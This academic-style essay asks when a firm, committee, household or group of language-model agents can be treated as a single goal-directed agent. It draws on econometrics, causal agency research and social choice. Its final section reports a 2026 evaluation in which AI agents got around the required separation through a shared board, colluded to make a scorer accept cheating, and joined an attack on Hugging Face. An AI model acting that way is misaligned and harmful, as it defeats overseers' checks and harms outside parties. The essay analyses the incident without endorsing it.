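Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether an observer can consistently read a machine's internal states as beliefs, so that each new input changes the beliefs as Bayes' rule requires and each action is the best one given those beliefs and some goal. The beliefs may be false as long as they are consistent. This test doesn't compare predictions with those of a rival description. But it requires someone to know the machine's internal workings completely, and the updating and actions must be exactly right, so no retailer would pass.

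An instrumentalist can accept most of what Rajcic and Søgaard conclude. They hold that measuring goal-directedness reveals a relation between a system and the framework used to observe it, and that several readings of one system can be equally good if each predicts well in its own context. The claim about the retailer was already relative in this way. One description beat another by 7.8 nats on 100 specified decisions, with a specified boundary and specified information. Anyone who keeps those choices fixed will get the same number, and in that sense the result is as objective as any other score. Changing the choices changes the number, so whoever reports it has to report them too. The instrumentalist does have to give up the bare statement that a firm is 0.19 nats goal-directed, as though this were a property like its headcount. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures as practical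 tools, as long as people state the assumptions and keep to settings that suit the measures.

Granularity matters less on this view, but it is still a concern. If two goals predict the same decisions, a forecaster can use either one, and needs to choose only when their predictions are about to diverge. Observing more decisions of the same kind won't help with that choice. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions: the observer sees everything, the agent pursues its goal optimally, the agent carries that goal perfectly into new environments, and the observer can design those environments. An analyst can't count on the first three holding for a retailer, but a regulator or a competitor can sometimes design the conditions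 the retailer faces.

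## Testing whether it still holds when something is changed

Before the retailer makes its next 100 decisions, the government introduces a tax on price promotions. Matching a competitor's cut now loses money in many situations where it used to be profitable, and the retailer knows this. The analyst who assumes profit-seeking includes the tax in the calculation and is again right 80 times. The analyst who assumes habit still predicts whatever the retailer did a year earlier, before the tax, and is right only 55 times. Both keep their old probabilities, 0.8 and 0.85.

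The profit description scores −0.50 per decision, as before. The habit description scores

0.55 ln 0.85 + 0.45 ln 0.15 = −0.94

This is worse than the −0.69 that a coin toss would score. The habit description is still right more than half the time, but its predictions are too confident, and each of its 45 misses carries a penalty of 1.90 nats.

The third analyst, who combined the two descriptions, also does badly. Suppose that both descriptions are right on 40 of the new decisions and both are wrong on 5. On the other 55 they disagree, and there profit is right 40 times and habit 15. The log scores for each set of 100 decisions are then:

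| | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises quarterly profit | −50.0 | −50.0 |
| Repeats last year's response | −42.3 | −94.3 |
| Combination of the two | −35.2 | −60.5 |
| Coin toss | −69.3 | −69.3 |

A regulator who chose a description by its past record would have picked the combination, with the habit description as second choice. But the habit description is useless for predicting the effect of a tax. Last year's responses are the same whatever the tax rate, so the description implies that the tax will change nothing.

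Lowering the habit description's probability to 0.55 would have raised its score to −68.8, almost the same as the score from tossing a coin. But the analyst could learn the 0.55 figure only from decisions made after the tax, and the regulator has to set the tax rate before those decisions are made.

The tax is a good test because it increased the number of decisions on which the two descriptions differ, from 25 in the old data to 55 in the new.

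But the profit description's advantage may not last. In the second year of the tax, last year's responses already reflect the tax, so the habit description may be right 85 times again. An analyst who looked only at data from that year onwards would see no sign that it had ever failed. The agent description is most useful just after a change, which is the period that someone planning the change wants to know about.

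The profit description is also only assumed to stay right 80 per cent of the time. A retailer whose pricing committee meets once a quarter could keep matching price cuts for months after this stopped being profitable. It would still be pursuing profit, but less competently. And if a recession began in the same month as the tax, either could explain a change in the retailer's behaviour. The regulator could separate their effects by taxing promotions in some regions before others, if the retailer sets its prices region by region.

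### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem in their own forecasting models. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the use of large statistical models to compare government policies. The models had this form:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y is the state of the economy in period t, x is outside influences, including government policy, and e is random shocks. θ is a set of numbers that economists estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, they substituted its future course for x, kept F and θ the same, and calculated the result.

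This works only if F and θ don't depend on the policy. Lucas argued that in general they do, because they summarise the decisions of households and firms. People choose what is best for them given their expectations, and a new policy gives them reason to change those expectations. His argument is now called the Lucas critique.

Household spending makes a simple example. In Milton Friedman's theory, which Lucas uses, people spend a fixed share k of their permanent income, roughly what they can expect to receive over the long run, and temporary ups and downs make no difference. An economist who sees only people's actual incomes will estimate that an extra pound of income raises spending by

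k × Var(permanent) / (Var(permanent) + Var(temporary))

Suppose k is 0.9 and half the past variation in income was temporary. The statistical model then estimates that people spend 45 pence of each extra pound, and it will forecast well as long as incomes keep varying in the same way. But it gives the same estimate for a one-off government payment and a permanent tax cut. Friedman's theory predicts almost no extra spending from the payment if everyone knows it is a one-off, and 90 pence in the pound from the tax cut if everyone believes it is permanent.

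Lucas accepted that the models forecast well, and expected them to improve. He argued that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy rule. He noticed that forecasters seldom used data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and shifted an equation after a run of errors in one direction to cancel them. These practices make sense if the model's parameters, θ, drift. Lucas borrowed a model from Cooley and Prescott in which θ takes a small random step each period. Recent data then give good forecasts one period ahead, but the steps accumulate. If each step has variance s², the variance after n periods is ns², which grows without limit. Part of the drift, he suggested, comes from people adjusting their decisions to changing conditions. A forecaster who keeps updating the estimates can follow such changes after they happen and still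 be unable to predict the effects of a new tax.

The critique pushed many economists towards models built from people's goals and expectations, which they hoped would stay the same when policy changed. This is the argument for preferring the profit description of the retailer. But *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on an economics blog, expresses astonishment that Lucas and his followers thought their own models were immune. Those models supposedly rest only on tastes, technology and resources, yet they also assume that people correctly anticipate future prices. The objection seems partly right, because calling something a goal does not make it stable. If the tax led the retailer's owners to sell to a fund that wanted cash within a year, the retailer would drop the goal of quarterly profit along with the habit.

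Hendry (2000) disputes how much of the models' failure the critique explains. He attributes forecast failure to large, unanticipated shifts in what he calls deterministic factors, such as the average levels around which figures vary. On this view, a model can forecast badly and still be useful for judging a policy, because the shift may have had nothing to do with the policy. So if a habit description fails in the month of a recession, the tax may not be the cause, which is another reason to include a region without the tax for comparison.

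### Systems that would act differently

Some researchers think that adjusting to a change like the tax is what makes something an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe but would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

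They use the rock to criticise Orseau and colleagues' method of comparing agents with devices, which is based only on what a system actually does. That method might classify the rock as an agent, because the rock's behaviour is optimal for a simple goal. Testing what happens when the pipe is varied rules out this mistake. This kind of test also rules out Dennett's lectern as an agent, because the lectern would stay where it was even if staying put no longer kept it at the centre of the civilised world.

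Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that heads right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. The experimenter can now change the ice, the cheese or both:

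| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese, heading right | Chance of cheese, heading left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that is after the cheese should switch sides when either number changes, and switch back when both do. If it only has a habit of going right, it will look just as sensible under the original conditions, but it will keep going right whichever numbers change.

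The mouse has to be able to find out about each change. Kenton and colleagues imagine the experimenter keeping a new setting in place over many trials, so that the mouse can learn from earlier ones. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a rule, is not a useful test, because even a very clever mouse would go the wrong way. Similarly, a regulator who imposes a surprise charge on last month's promotions won't learn how the retailer would respond to a tax it knew about in advance.

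The experimenter can use further interventions to work out what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of reaching the cheese. A similar test can help show whether the retailer wants profit or market share when its prices affect profit only through market share, which observation alone could not settle. An investor could guarantee the retailer a fixed profit for the year, whatever its share. If the retailer still changed its prices after learning that shoppers had become more sensitive to price, that would suggest it valued market share for its own sake. But it might be protecting this year's share for the sake of next year's profit, so the guarantee would have to last long enough to rule that out.

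The procedure also checks whether a response happens because of what it achieves. If the mouse is really deciding, its choice should stop depending on the ice and the cheese when that choice no longer affects where it ends up. A retailer's prices might rise with the tax simply because its software adds the tax to every price on the website. An easy way to check is to look at an item that is out of stock, since its price has little effect on sales. If that price moves with the others, the software is probably responsible.

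If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat fails the test because it will still switch the heater on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished program usually doesn't. The retailer's printed price list is like the thermostat, and the pricing committee that revises it each quarter is part of the process that created it. Because the list changes only quarterly, an analyst may find that the retailer adapts to the tax over a year but not over a week.

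Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must make the best choice in every situation and must never switch between equally good choices without a reason. A retailer that takes the more profitable option 80 per cent of the time doesn't meet these conditions. The experimenter must also be able to alter every cause in the model in almost any way, and measuring exactly how the mouse behaves under each setting would take infinitely many trials.

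The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. If the analyst leaves out the real goal but includes its causes, the procedure will label those causes as goals. For example, if a model of a retailer included market share but not profit, market share would look like the retailer's ultimate goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that someone has to decide by hand which variables are ordinary events and which are the rules governing them, and that the result is only a yes or a no. For a firm, it is probably better to keep the idea of testing a change but drop the yes-or-no verdict. An analyst can make the change, or wait for someone else to make it, and then score how well each of the two descriptions predicts what follows.

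### One agent as a summary of many

The retailer consists of buyers, regional managers and a pricing committee, and an analyst who calls it an agent is treating them all as one agent. Kenton and colleagues didn't design their procedure to justify this step. When a person and a robot have the same goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which the researchers regard as an error.

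Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give an exact condition for when the replacement is legitimate. They start from a detailed model with many agents and a simple model with fewer, perhaps only one. One translation turns events in the detailed model into events in the simple one, such as a thousand shelf prices into one average price. Another does the same for interventions, so that a new bonus scheme for the managers might become a change in the retailer's goal. The simple model is a faithful summary, or causal abstraction, if it doesn't matter whether we translate before or after intervening:

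P(translated events | intervention in the detailed model) = P(events | translated intervention in the simple model)

This has to hold for every intervention that has a translation, and also when nobody intervenes. In a stronger version, every intervention in the simple model must correspond to one that someone could make in the detailed model. An analyst could then talk about changing the retailer's goal only if some change to its staff, rules or pay had the same effect.

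Jørgensen and colleagues use the example of an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and its only goal is accuracy. The actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. Neither aims to get the most reward. But suppose there are two actions, and the first leads to a good state with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.7. The chance of a reward is 0.8 in the good state and 0.2 otherwise. An accurate critic will rate the actions 0.26 and 0.62, so the actor takes the second. If the 0.1 becomes 0.9, the critic raises the first action's rating to 0.74 and the actor switches. A single agent whose only goal was reward would have made the same choices, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for every setting of these probabilities.

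Kenton and colleagues had already suggested, but not proved, that one could describe the pair as a single agent. They warned that the choice of model affects conclusions about safety. An analyst who treated the critic as the only decision-maker would conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings, when in practice it does. Similarly, a company that rewards its forecasters for accuracy and tells its buyers to follow the forecasts may pursue sales even though no department has sales as its goal.

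The simple model doesn't cover interventions on the critic, however, because nothing in it corresponds to the critic. Suppose someone freezes the critic's ratings at 0.26 and 0.62 before the 0.1 becomes 0.9. The actor will keep taking the old action, although the other one now yields more reward. Someone who treated the actor and critic as one reward-seeking agent would not have expected this. Similarly, a regulator can treat the retailer as one agent when setting a tax, but would need the detailed model to predict what happens if the forecasting office closes.

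A shared goal isn't enough to make a group behave as one agent. We can restate another of their examples with two regional managers who both want the highest total profit. Total profit is 2 if both raise prices, 1 if both hold them and 0 if they do different things. If each manager does what is best given the other's choice, they may stay at 1, because neither can gain by changing alone. One agent choosing for both would always get 2, so a one-agent model misses this possible outcome. The one-agent model becomes faithful if each manager chooses assuming that the other will adapt.

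Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if every member of a group follows a rule that never changes, no faithful summary in the stronger sense can turn the group into a non-trivial agent. They call an agent non-trivial if its way of responding to what it observes differs between at least two settings of its surroundings, which excludes an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Members with fixed rules respond to any given observation in the same way before and after a change to their surroundings, so their combined response is also the same. For example, twenty branches that always apply the same price list will not start adjusting their prices together to avoid a tax.

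The result also requires the summary to distinguish between situations in which the members act differently. If each branch always cuts its prices on rainy days and the summary leaves out the weather, the chain will seem to have changed its policy after a wet spring, though no branch has. The result also does not apply when something in the group adjusts the rules. For example, if head office replaces the managers of unprofitable branches, the chain can adapt even though no manager ever changes their mind.

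### Countries as agents in a simulation

Exact summaries are rare outside simple models, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured the error of an approximate one. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen likes some pollution at home for the benefits that come with it, but dislikes the world total. An intervention, which might represent a tax or a campaign, reduces citizens' liking for pollution by different amounts. The simulation then calculates where the votes settle when citizens take the other countries into account.

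The simple model replaces all the citizens with five agents, one per country. If a country gains Aq − Bq² from its own pollution q and loses DQ² from the world total Q, its best choice satisfies

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

so it pollutes less when the world total is higher. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how changes to individual citizens should alter the ratio A/B for each country. The researchers then tested the simple model on 500 new interventions. The table gives its average absolute error, added up over the countries.

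| How each country votes | Countries as agents | Constant forecast | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments between them give them a reason to be honest. The country then chooses the level with the highest total benefit. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has exactly the same form as the country's utility function, so the researchers knew beforehand that a perfect summary existed. The 95.0 per cent mainly confirms that the network found it. The result for the median vote is more interesting because nothing guaranteed it. Choosing one number on a scale also avoids the paradoxes that majority voting can produce on linked questions. With a random dictator, each country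 draws one citizen and chooses the level that suits that person. The outcome then depends heavily on who is drawn, and treating the country as one agent with stable preferences made the forecasts worse than ignoring the intervention.

These percentages make the agent description look too good, because they compare it with a very weak baseline, the constant forecast. That forecast always predicts the pollution level that would have occurred without any intervention, so it makes the same mistake as the habit description after the tax. Any method that used the interventions would probably have beaten it under the first two voting systems. A fairer baseline would be a network of the same size, trained on the same 1,000 interventions, that predicted pollution directly without modelling countries as having goals. Without that comparison, the simulation shows that countries can be modelled accurately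 as agents, but not that doing so improves prediction.

The new interventions also came from the same distribution as the old ones. A harder check would be to train both models on small taxes and test them on large ones, or to let a sixth country join. Modeling the country's goal might help in these cases, because the equation above gives the country's response to a world total outside the training data, whereas the direct network would have to extrapolate.

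### Choosing what to change

In 2022, the biologist Michael Levin proposed ranking systems by the means of influence that work on them. To change what a mechanical clock does, you have to alter its parts. With a thermostat, you can just reset the target temperature, without knowing anything about the wiring. You can train a dog with rewards, and a person may respond to a good argument. Further along this scale, you need to know less about the mechanism and more about what the system wants and believes. Levin treats a system's place on the scale as a question for experiment.

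The proposal suits a regulator, who has to choose a means of influence anyway. But most systems respond to several means. A person may yield to an argument, a payment or a sedative, so anyone ranking systems this way has to say whether the rank depends on the most sophisticated means that works or the cheapest. It also matters why a means works. Paying bonuses to branches that sell more, and closing the rest, can change a chain's behavior much as rewards change a dog's, even though no branch has learned anything. And if a report on the cost of price wars persuades a retailer to end one, it may have persuaded just one director, and a second report might fail if that director has left.

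For the retailer, the choice comes down to something like this:

| If the retailer's price cuts come from | Change | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A goal, such as profit | Which choices serve the goal, for example by taxing promotions | Fewer promotions, but also a search for untaxed substitutes such as loyalty vouchers |
| A habit, such as repeating last year's response | The rule itself, or whatever triggers it | Little response to a tax until someone reviews the rule |
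| The separate choices of its regional managers | The managers' own incentives, such as a bonus on sales volume | Little response to pressure on head office unless it changes what the managers gain |

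## When the members of a group add up to one agent

A chain can cut prices in a pattern that looks planned when its regional managers are each trying to earn a bonus. A forecaster can describe the chain as one agent only if one goal and one body of information together predict what it does. The philosopher Pettit's *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* defines an agent much as List does, but adds that it must form its beliefs and act on them reliably in normal conditions. His simplest example is a small robot that sets fallen bottles upright on a table.

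The robot has one program, whereas a company has many people who may disagree about the facts, want different things and ignore head office. To add up to one agent, they have to reach judgments that don't contradict one another and rank their options without preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They also have to act on the result even when they would have chosen something else. Pettit argues that companies manage this because they have a decision-making structure, and that an observer can use it to predict how a company's judgments would change with new evidence. Some people object that a company is only a web of contracts, like a market, and that markets aren't agents. Pettit replies that animals and trees are both made of cells, yet nobody concludes that animals aren't agents because trees aren't.

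### Majorities that contradict themselves

Suppose the retailer's pricing committee has three members, and a competitor has just cut its prices. All three agree that the retailer should match the cut if it is going to last and customers would otherwise leave, and should not match it if either of these is false. They vote on all three questions:

| | Will the cut last? | Would customers leave? | Match the cut? |
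|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Yes | No | No |
| Sales | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stores | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma. A forecaster who knows that the retailer wants profit and reads the first two votes in the minutes will confidently predict that it will match the price cut. The buying department may read the same votes and plan for a long price war that the pricing department has decided not to join. No single set of beliefs would then predict what both departments do.

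If each of the three members answered the two factual questions by tossing a coin, the dilemma would arise about 9 per cent of the time. It requires one member who accepts both premises and two who each reject a different one, which happens in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers. In a very large committee that also votes by coin toss, the chance approaches 25 per cent, because each premise has an even chance of winning a majority but only about a quarter of the members accept both. Real committees discuss the evidence before they vote, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the dilemma occurs in practice.

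A committee's goals can fail to add up as well. Suppose the members are choosing between matching the cut, holding prices and sending out vouchers:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Match | Hold | Vouchers |
| Sales | Hold | Vouchers | Match |
| Stores | Vouchers | Match | Hold |

Two members out of three prefer matching to holding, two prefer holding to vouchers, and two prefer vouchers to matching. A utility function for the committee would have to satisfy

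U(match) > U(hold) > U(vouchers) > U(match)

which is impossible. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then pits the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins. The chair can get any of the three results by choosing the order. Someone who knows the order and the three rankings can predict the outcome exactly, without ascribing any goal to the committee.

If all rankings were equally likely, three members and three options would produce a cycle about 6 per cent of the time, and a very large group about 9 per cent. Cycles disappear when the options lie on a single scale and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. With cuts of 5, 10 or 15 per cent, for example, the middle member's favourite beats both other options. The median vote in Jørgensen and colleagues' simulated countries was a choice of this kind.

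### Procedures and what they cost

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can solve the discursive dilemma if it meets three conditions. The procedure must accept any combination of consistent individual views, count all members equally, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. On linked questions like the committee's, a procedure that meets all three will sometimes leave a question open or produce a contradiction. Their book *Group Agency* (2011) examines procedures that avoid these failures by giving up one of the conditions.

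With premise-based voting, the committee votes on the two factual questions and deduces the answer to the third. The retailer then matches the cut, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. With three premises, the company could even do something that every member opposes, because each premise would pass by two votes to one if each member rejected a different one. Members also have a reason to misreport their views. Finance opposes matching the cut and could prevent it by claiming to believe that the cut won't last. Premise-based voting is convenient for a forecaster, though, because the committee's recorded beliefs determine what the company does.

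Another procedure, which Pettit calls the straw-vote procedure, relies on feedback. Members vote on each question in turn, check the result against what they have already accepted, and look for a compromise when they find a contradiction. The committee might decide to match the cut after all, or go back and decide that the cut won't last. This takes time, and the members' opinions alone don't determine which of the three votes they will overturn. Pettit sees this as a strength, because the group then makes up its own mind instead of taking its view from a formula. But it makes the group harder to predict, especially if the chair can influence which vote the members reopen.

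The committee could also delegate, letting Finance judge how long the cut will last and Sales judge what customers will do. The answers can't conflict, because nobody votes on the conclusion. But the company loses what the other members know, such as Stores' reasons for doubting that the cut would last, which may have been good. In the extreme case, a chief executive decides everything and the company is as consistent as that person, but Pettit says that such a group has only its leader's mind and not one of its own. The best rival description is then "does what the chief executive wants", which may predict the company's behavior better than any goal ascribed to the company.

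These procedures help only if members act on the result. In Pettit's account, members do so partly because they want outsiders to trust the company's word. If its officers sign a loan agreement under the company's rules, unhappy shareholders can't later say that the officers misreported what the company intended. This gives a forecaster some reason to believe what a company announces, although Pettit sets aside cases in which it means to deceive.

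### Whether Congress can intend anything

When a statute doesn't clearly cover a case, a judge may ask what the legislature intended. In *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle used majority cycles to argue that this question has no answer and that "legislative intent" is a contradiction in terms. Each member of Congress has their own reasons for a vote, and no method of combining them is guaranteed to produce a coherent result. Some other bill could often have beaten the one that passed, if it had reached the floor. Which bills get there, and in what order, depends on committees, leaders and rules.

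Many lawyers share the doubt. Manning (2015) describes how textualists instead ask how a reasonable person would read the words of the statute, and finds that similar scepticism underlies most competing theories. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* argues, by contrast, that groups like Congress do make decisions, and that looking for intent means using the legislative record to work out what those decisions mean, without imagining a mind behind them. The disagreement affects current cases. US courts use the "major questions" doctrine to limit the powers that agencies can claim under a statute. Postell writes in *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* that the version championed by Justice Barrett rests on a claim about what Congress does and does not intend.

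Shepsle's argument seems strongest for cases that Congress never considered. A judge who asks what Congress would have decided must predict its choice under changed conditions. If the members' preferences form a cycle, the answer depends on an order of voting that nobody chose, so the judge has nothing to discover. But Shepsle shows only that cycles are possible. Where members' preferences line up along one scale, the median member's position is stable, and a forecaster can treat the chamber as an agent that holds that position. Even when there is a cycle, the bills in it may share a provision. If every version that could have won bans lead in paint, the judge can safely say that Congress opposed lead in paint.

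The wider system of government may also be more consistent than Congress. Pettit points out that a US law needs the support of both houses and the President, and that the Supreme Court can strike it down if it conflicts with the constitution. That is a slow form of the feedback he recommends to committees.

### Couples who spend as two people

The standard theory of consumer demand is about individuals, but researchers usually apply it to whole households, as though a couple were a single agent with one utility function. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested this assumption directly against spending data.

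Their test relies on a surprising consequence of maximising. Suppose the price of petrol rises by a penny, and the household receives just enough extra money to afford what it bought before. We record the change in how much wine it buys. Then we put a penny on wine instead, compensate the household in the same way, and record the change in petrol. For a single maximiser, the two changes must be equal. If x_i is the quantity of good i, p_j the price of good j and m total spending, the compensated response is

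S_ij = ∂x_i/∂p_j + x_j ∂x_i/∂m

and S_ij must equal S_ji for every pair of goods. Economists call this Slutsky symmetry. It holds because a maximiser reaches any given level of satisfaction at the lowest possible cost. A small rise in the price of a good raises that cost in proportion to the amount bought, so the quantity of each good is the slope of the cost with respect to its price. S_ij is therefore the slope of a slope, taken first in one price and then in the other, and the order makes no difference.

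A couple can break this rule without wasting any money, because their spending also depends on how much weight each partner's wishes carry. Suppose a higher petrol price weakens the bargaining position of the partner who drives to work, and the other partner likes wine. For a single maximiser, wine purchases would respond to the petrol price by 1, and petrol purchases would respond to the wine price by 1. If the shift in weight adds 3 to the couple's wine response, their wine purchases respond to the petrol price by 4. Their petrol purchases respond to the wine price by only 1 if that price doesn't affect the weights.

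Browning and Chiappori assumed only that couples are efficient, meaning that neither partner could be better off without making the other worse off. All departures from symmetry must then come through one number, the balance of weight between the partners, so the table of S values is a symmetric table plus another in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Preston (2000) explains that for a household of k people, the added table has rank k − 1, so k − 1 of its rows are enough to build the others.

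Using a series of Canadian spending surveys, Browning and Chiappori rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. They also rejected the hypothesis that a couple's spending depends only on their total income and not on which partner receives it. They did not reject any of the conditions for an efficient couple.

The results for people living alone make this test convincing. If poor price data or badly chosen equations had caused the couples' failure, the single people would probably have failed too. Preston adds that household data frequently violate symmetry. The two-person description's success is weaker evidence because its conditions are looser and rule nothing out unless the data cover at least five goods. Couples also aren't always efficient. Christopher Udry (1994) found that in farming households in Burkina Faso, similar plots received different amounts of labour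 and fertiliser depending on whether a man or a woman controlled them.

These statistical rejections don't measure how much another model would improve predictions, so a supermarket forecasting couples' food spending might still do well to treat each couple as one person. But a government deciding whether to pay a child allowance to the mother or the father should not treat the couple as a single maximiser, because that implies the choice makes no difference.

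### Groups of language models

Researchers who study groups of AI models can repeat the same situation hundreds of times, which is rarely possible with committees or couples. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten language-model agents play a guessing game. Each proposes a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they aren't told how many others are playing. After each round, they are told only whether the total was too high or too low.

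Agents that all behave alike will usually fail at this game. Suppose the target is 63 and all ten agents guess 6, for a total of 60. If they all respond to "too low" by guessing 7, the total becomes 70, and they can alternate between the two totals indefinitely. They would reach 63 if three guessed 7 while the other seven stayed at 6. Groups of people can solve the game reliably by settling into complementary roles. In preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent.

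Riedl ran 200 games in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, occupation, personality and values. In the third, agents received personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The main games used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

To look for coordination, he used mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two people each show heads or tails, and their coins match in every other round but are otherwise random. Either coin alone tells you nothing about whether they will match next time, but seeing both tells you for certain. Information that is available only from the parts taken together is called synergy. One of Riedl's tests computes

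I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X_k now; V next)

where V describes the whole group and X_k is what member k does. In the game, V is the difference between the total and the target. For the two coins, V is whether they match, and the score is 1 − 0 − 0, or 1 bit.

The groups' average scores were positive in all three conditions after correction for small-sample bias. But only about 3.5 per cent of the games passed this test individually at the 5 per cent level, fewer than one would expect by chance. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling hundreds of games, so the test is of little use for diagnosing a single group.

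The conditions differed more clearly in how much information three agents' current guesses together gave about the group's next error. This amount was indistinguishable from zero in the first two conditions but clearly positive when agents had to think about one another. Agents in that condition also developed more stable differences in how they guessed. Adding a third agent's guess to those of the most informative pair gave almost no extra information, which suggests that each agent was adapting to the common feedback rather than to a complicated pattern among its partners.

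Success rates still did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor its opposite, redundancy (the same information appearing in several members), predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better. The instruction to think about others had an estimated positive effect on performance through synergy, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Three other models gave broadly similar results, while the smallest one tested, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept overshooting and undershooting.

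### Synergy, performance and goals

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should stop calling an AI system "more than the sum of its parts" unless they can show synergy. With two sources, the information about an outcome splits into four amounts: what only the first source provides, what only the second provides, what either provides on its own, and what they provide only together (synergy). Mutual information gives three equations for these four amounts, so the analyst has to choose a definition for one of them, and the published definitions sometimes disagree. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge this, and add that conclusions also depend on what the analyst counts as a part, an outcome and a time step.

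Their standard would make many loose claims testable, but synergy is a poor guide to whether a group has one goal. Suppose a chain's twenty branches follow one price list, which alternates weekly between high and low prices. Each branch's price this week reveals the chain's price next week, so the score is 1 − 20, or −19 bits. Yet we could describe the chain very well as having one goal and one body of information. The two coins score 1 bit, though nobody would say they are pursuing anything. Riedl makes the related point that synergy arises in very simple systems and doesn't imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness.

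The score also subtracts what each member reveals alone, which makes the members look less informative than they are. A group's total is calculated from its members' guesses, so with enough data, a forecaster who follows every member can never do worse than one who follows only the total. Describing the group as a whole helps when data are scarce or the members are hard to observe, because it takes one number instead of ten.

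How well a group performs is a further question. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, define collective intelligence as a group doing better than its best member could alone. They posted test problems on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents, and the agents together did worse than individual leading models. Most posts received no reply, and the agents often failed at tasks as simple as counting in sequence. With so little contact, they could hardly share one body of information either.

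A group can pass Li and colleagues' test without having a goal. The average of many people's guesses may be closer to the true weight of an ox than any single guess, even though the crowd has no goal. A board of directors, on the other hand, can pursue market share consistently for years and still make worse decisions than its best member would have made alone.

An experimenter could test whether Riedl's groups have a goal by changing the target halfway through a game, or by replacing three agents with ones that always guess 6, and seeing whether the rest compensate. Even if they did, the group could still be described as ten separate agents that are each trying to get the total right, because the experimenter gave every agent that task. Describing the group as one agent would be more useful if it also predicted what happens when the members' own goals differ.

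### One agent or 1,200

This question arose outside the laboratory in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work separately. The agents found a way to share a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings describes agents working together for several days to make the evaluation's scorer accept cheating.

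Journalists wrote about a "swarm" and a "hive mind". Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, thinks such reports gave a single protagonist to a process that had many. Agents on the board agreed on conventions, took on roles and handed work to successors, and some accepted setbacks to their own tasks to produce information others could use. But there were several coordinators, and the most prominent one did not lead the attack. The agents had no single procedure for making decisions, and some disobeyed. He concludes that this was "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

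About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board took no part in the attack. That alone doesn't count against describing the whole group as one agent, since a company might assign only 700 of its 1,200 employees to a project. Refusals are stronger evidence against that description. One agent called the activity malicious and decided not to participate, according to a passage that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. A forecaster who assumed the group had one goal would have been wrong about that agent, but would not have expected the shared conventions or the handing over of work if they had assumed 1,200 independent agents. The group is probably best described as many agents that shared some of their information and whose goals only partly agreed.

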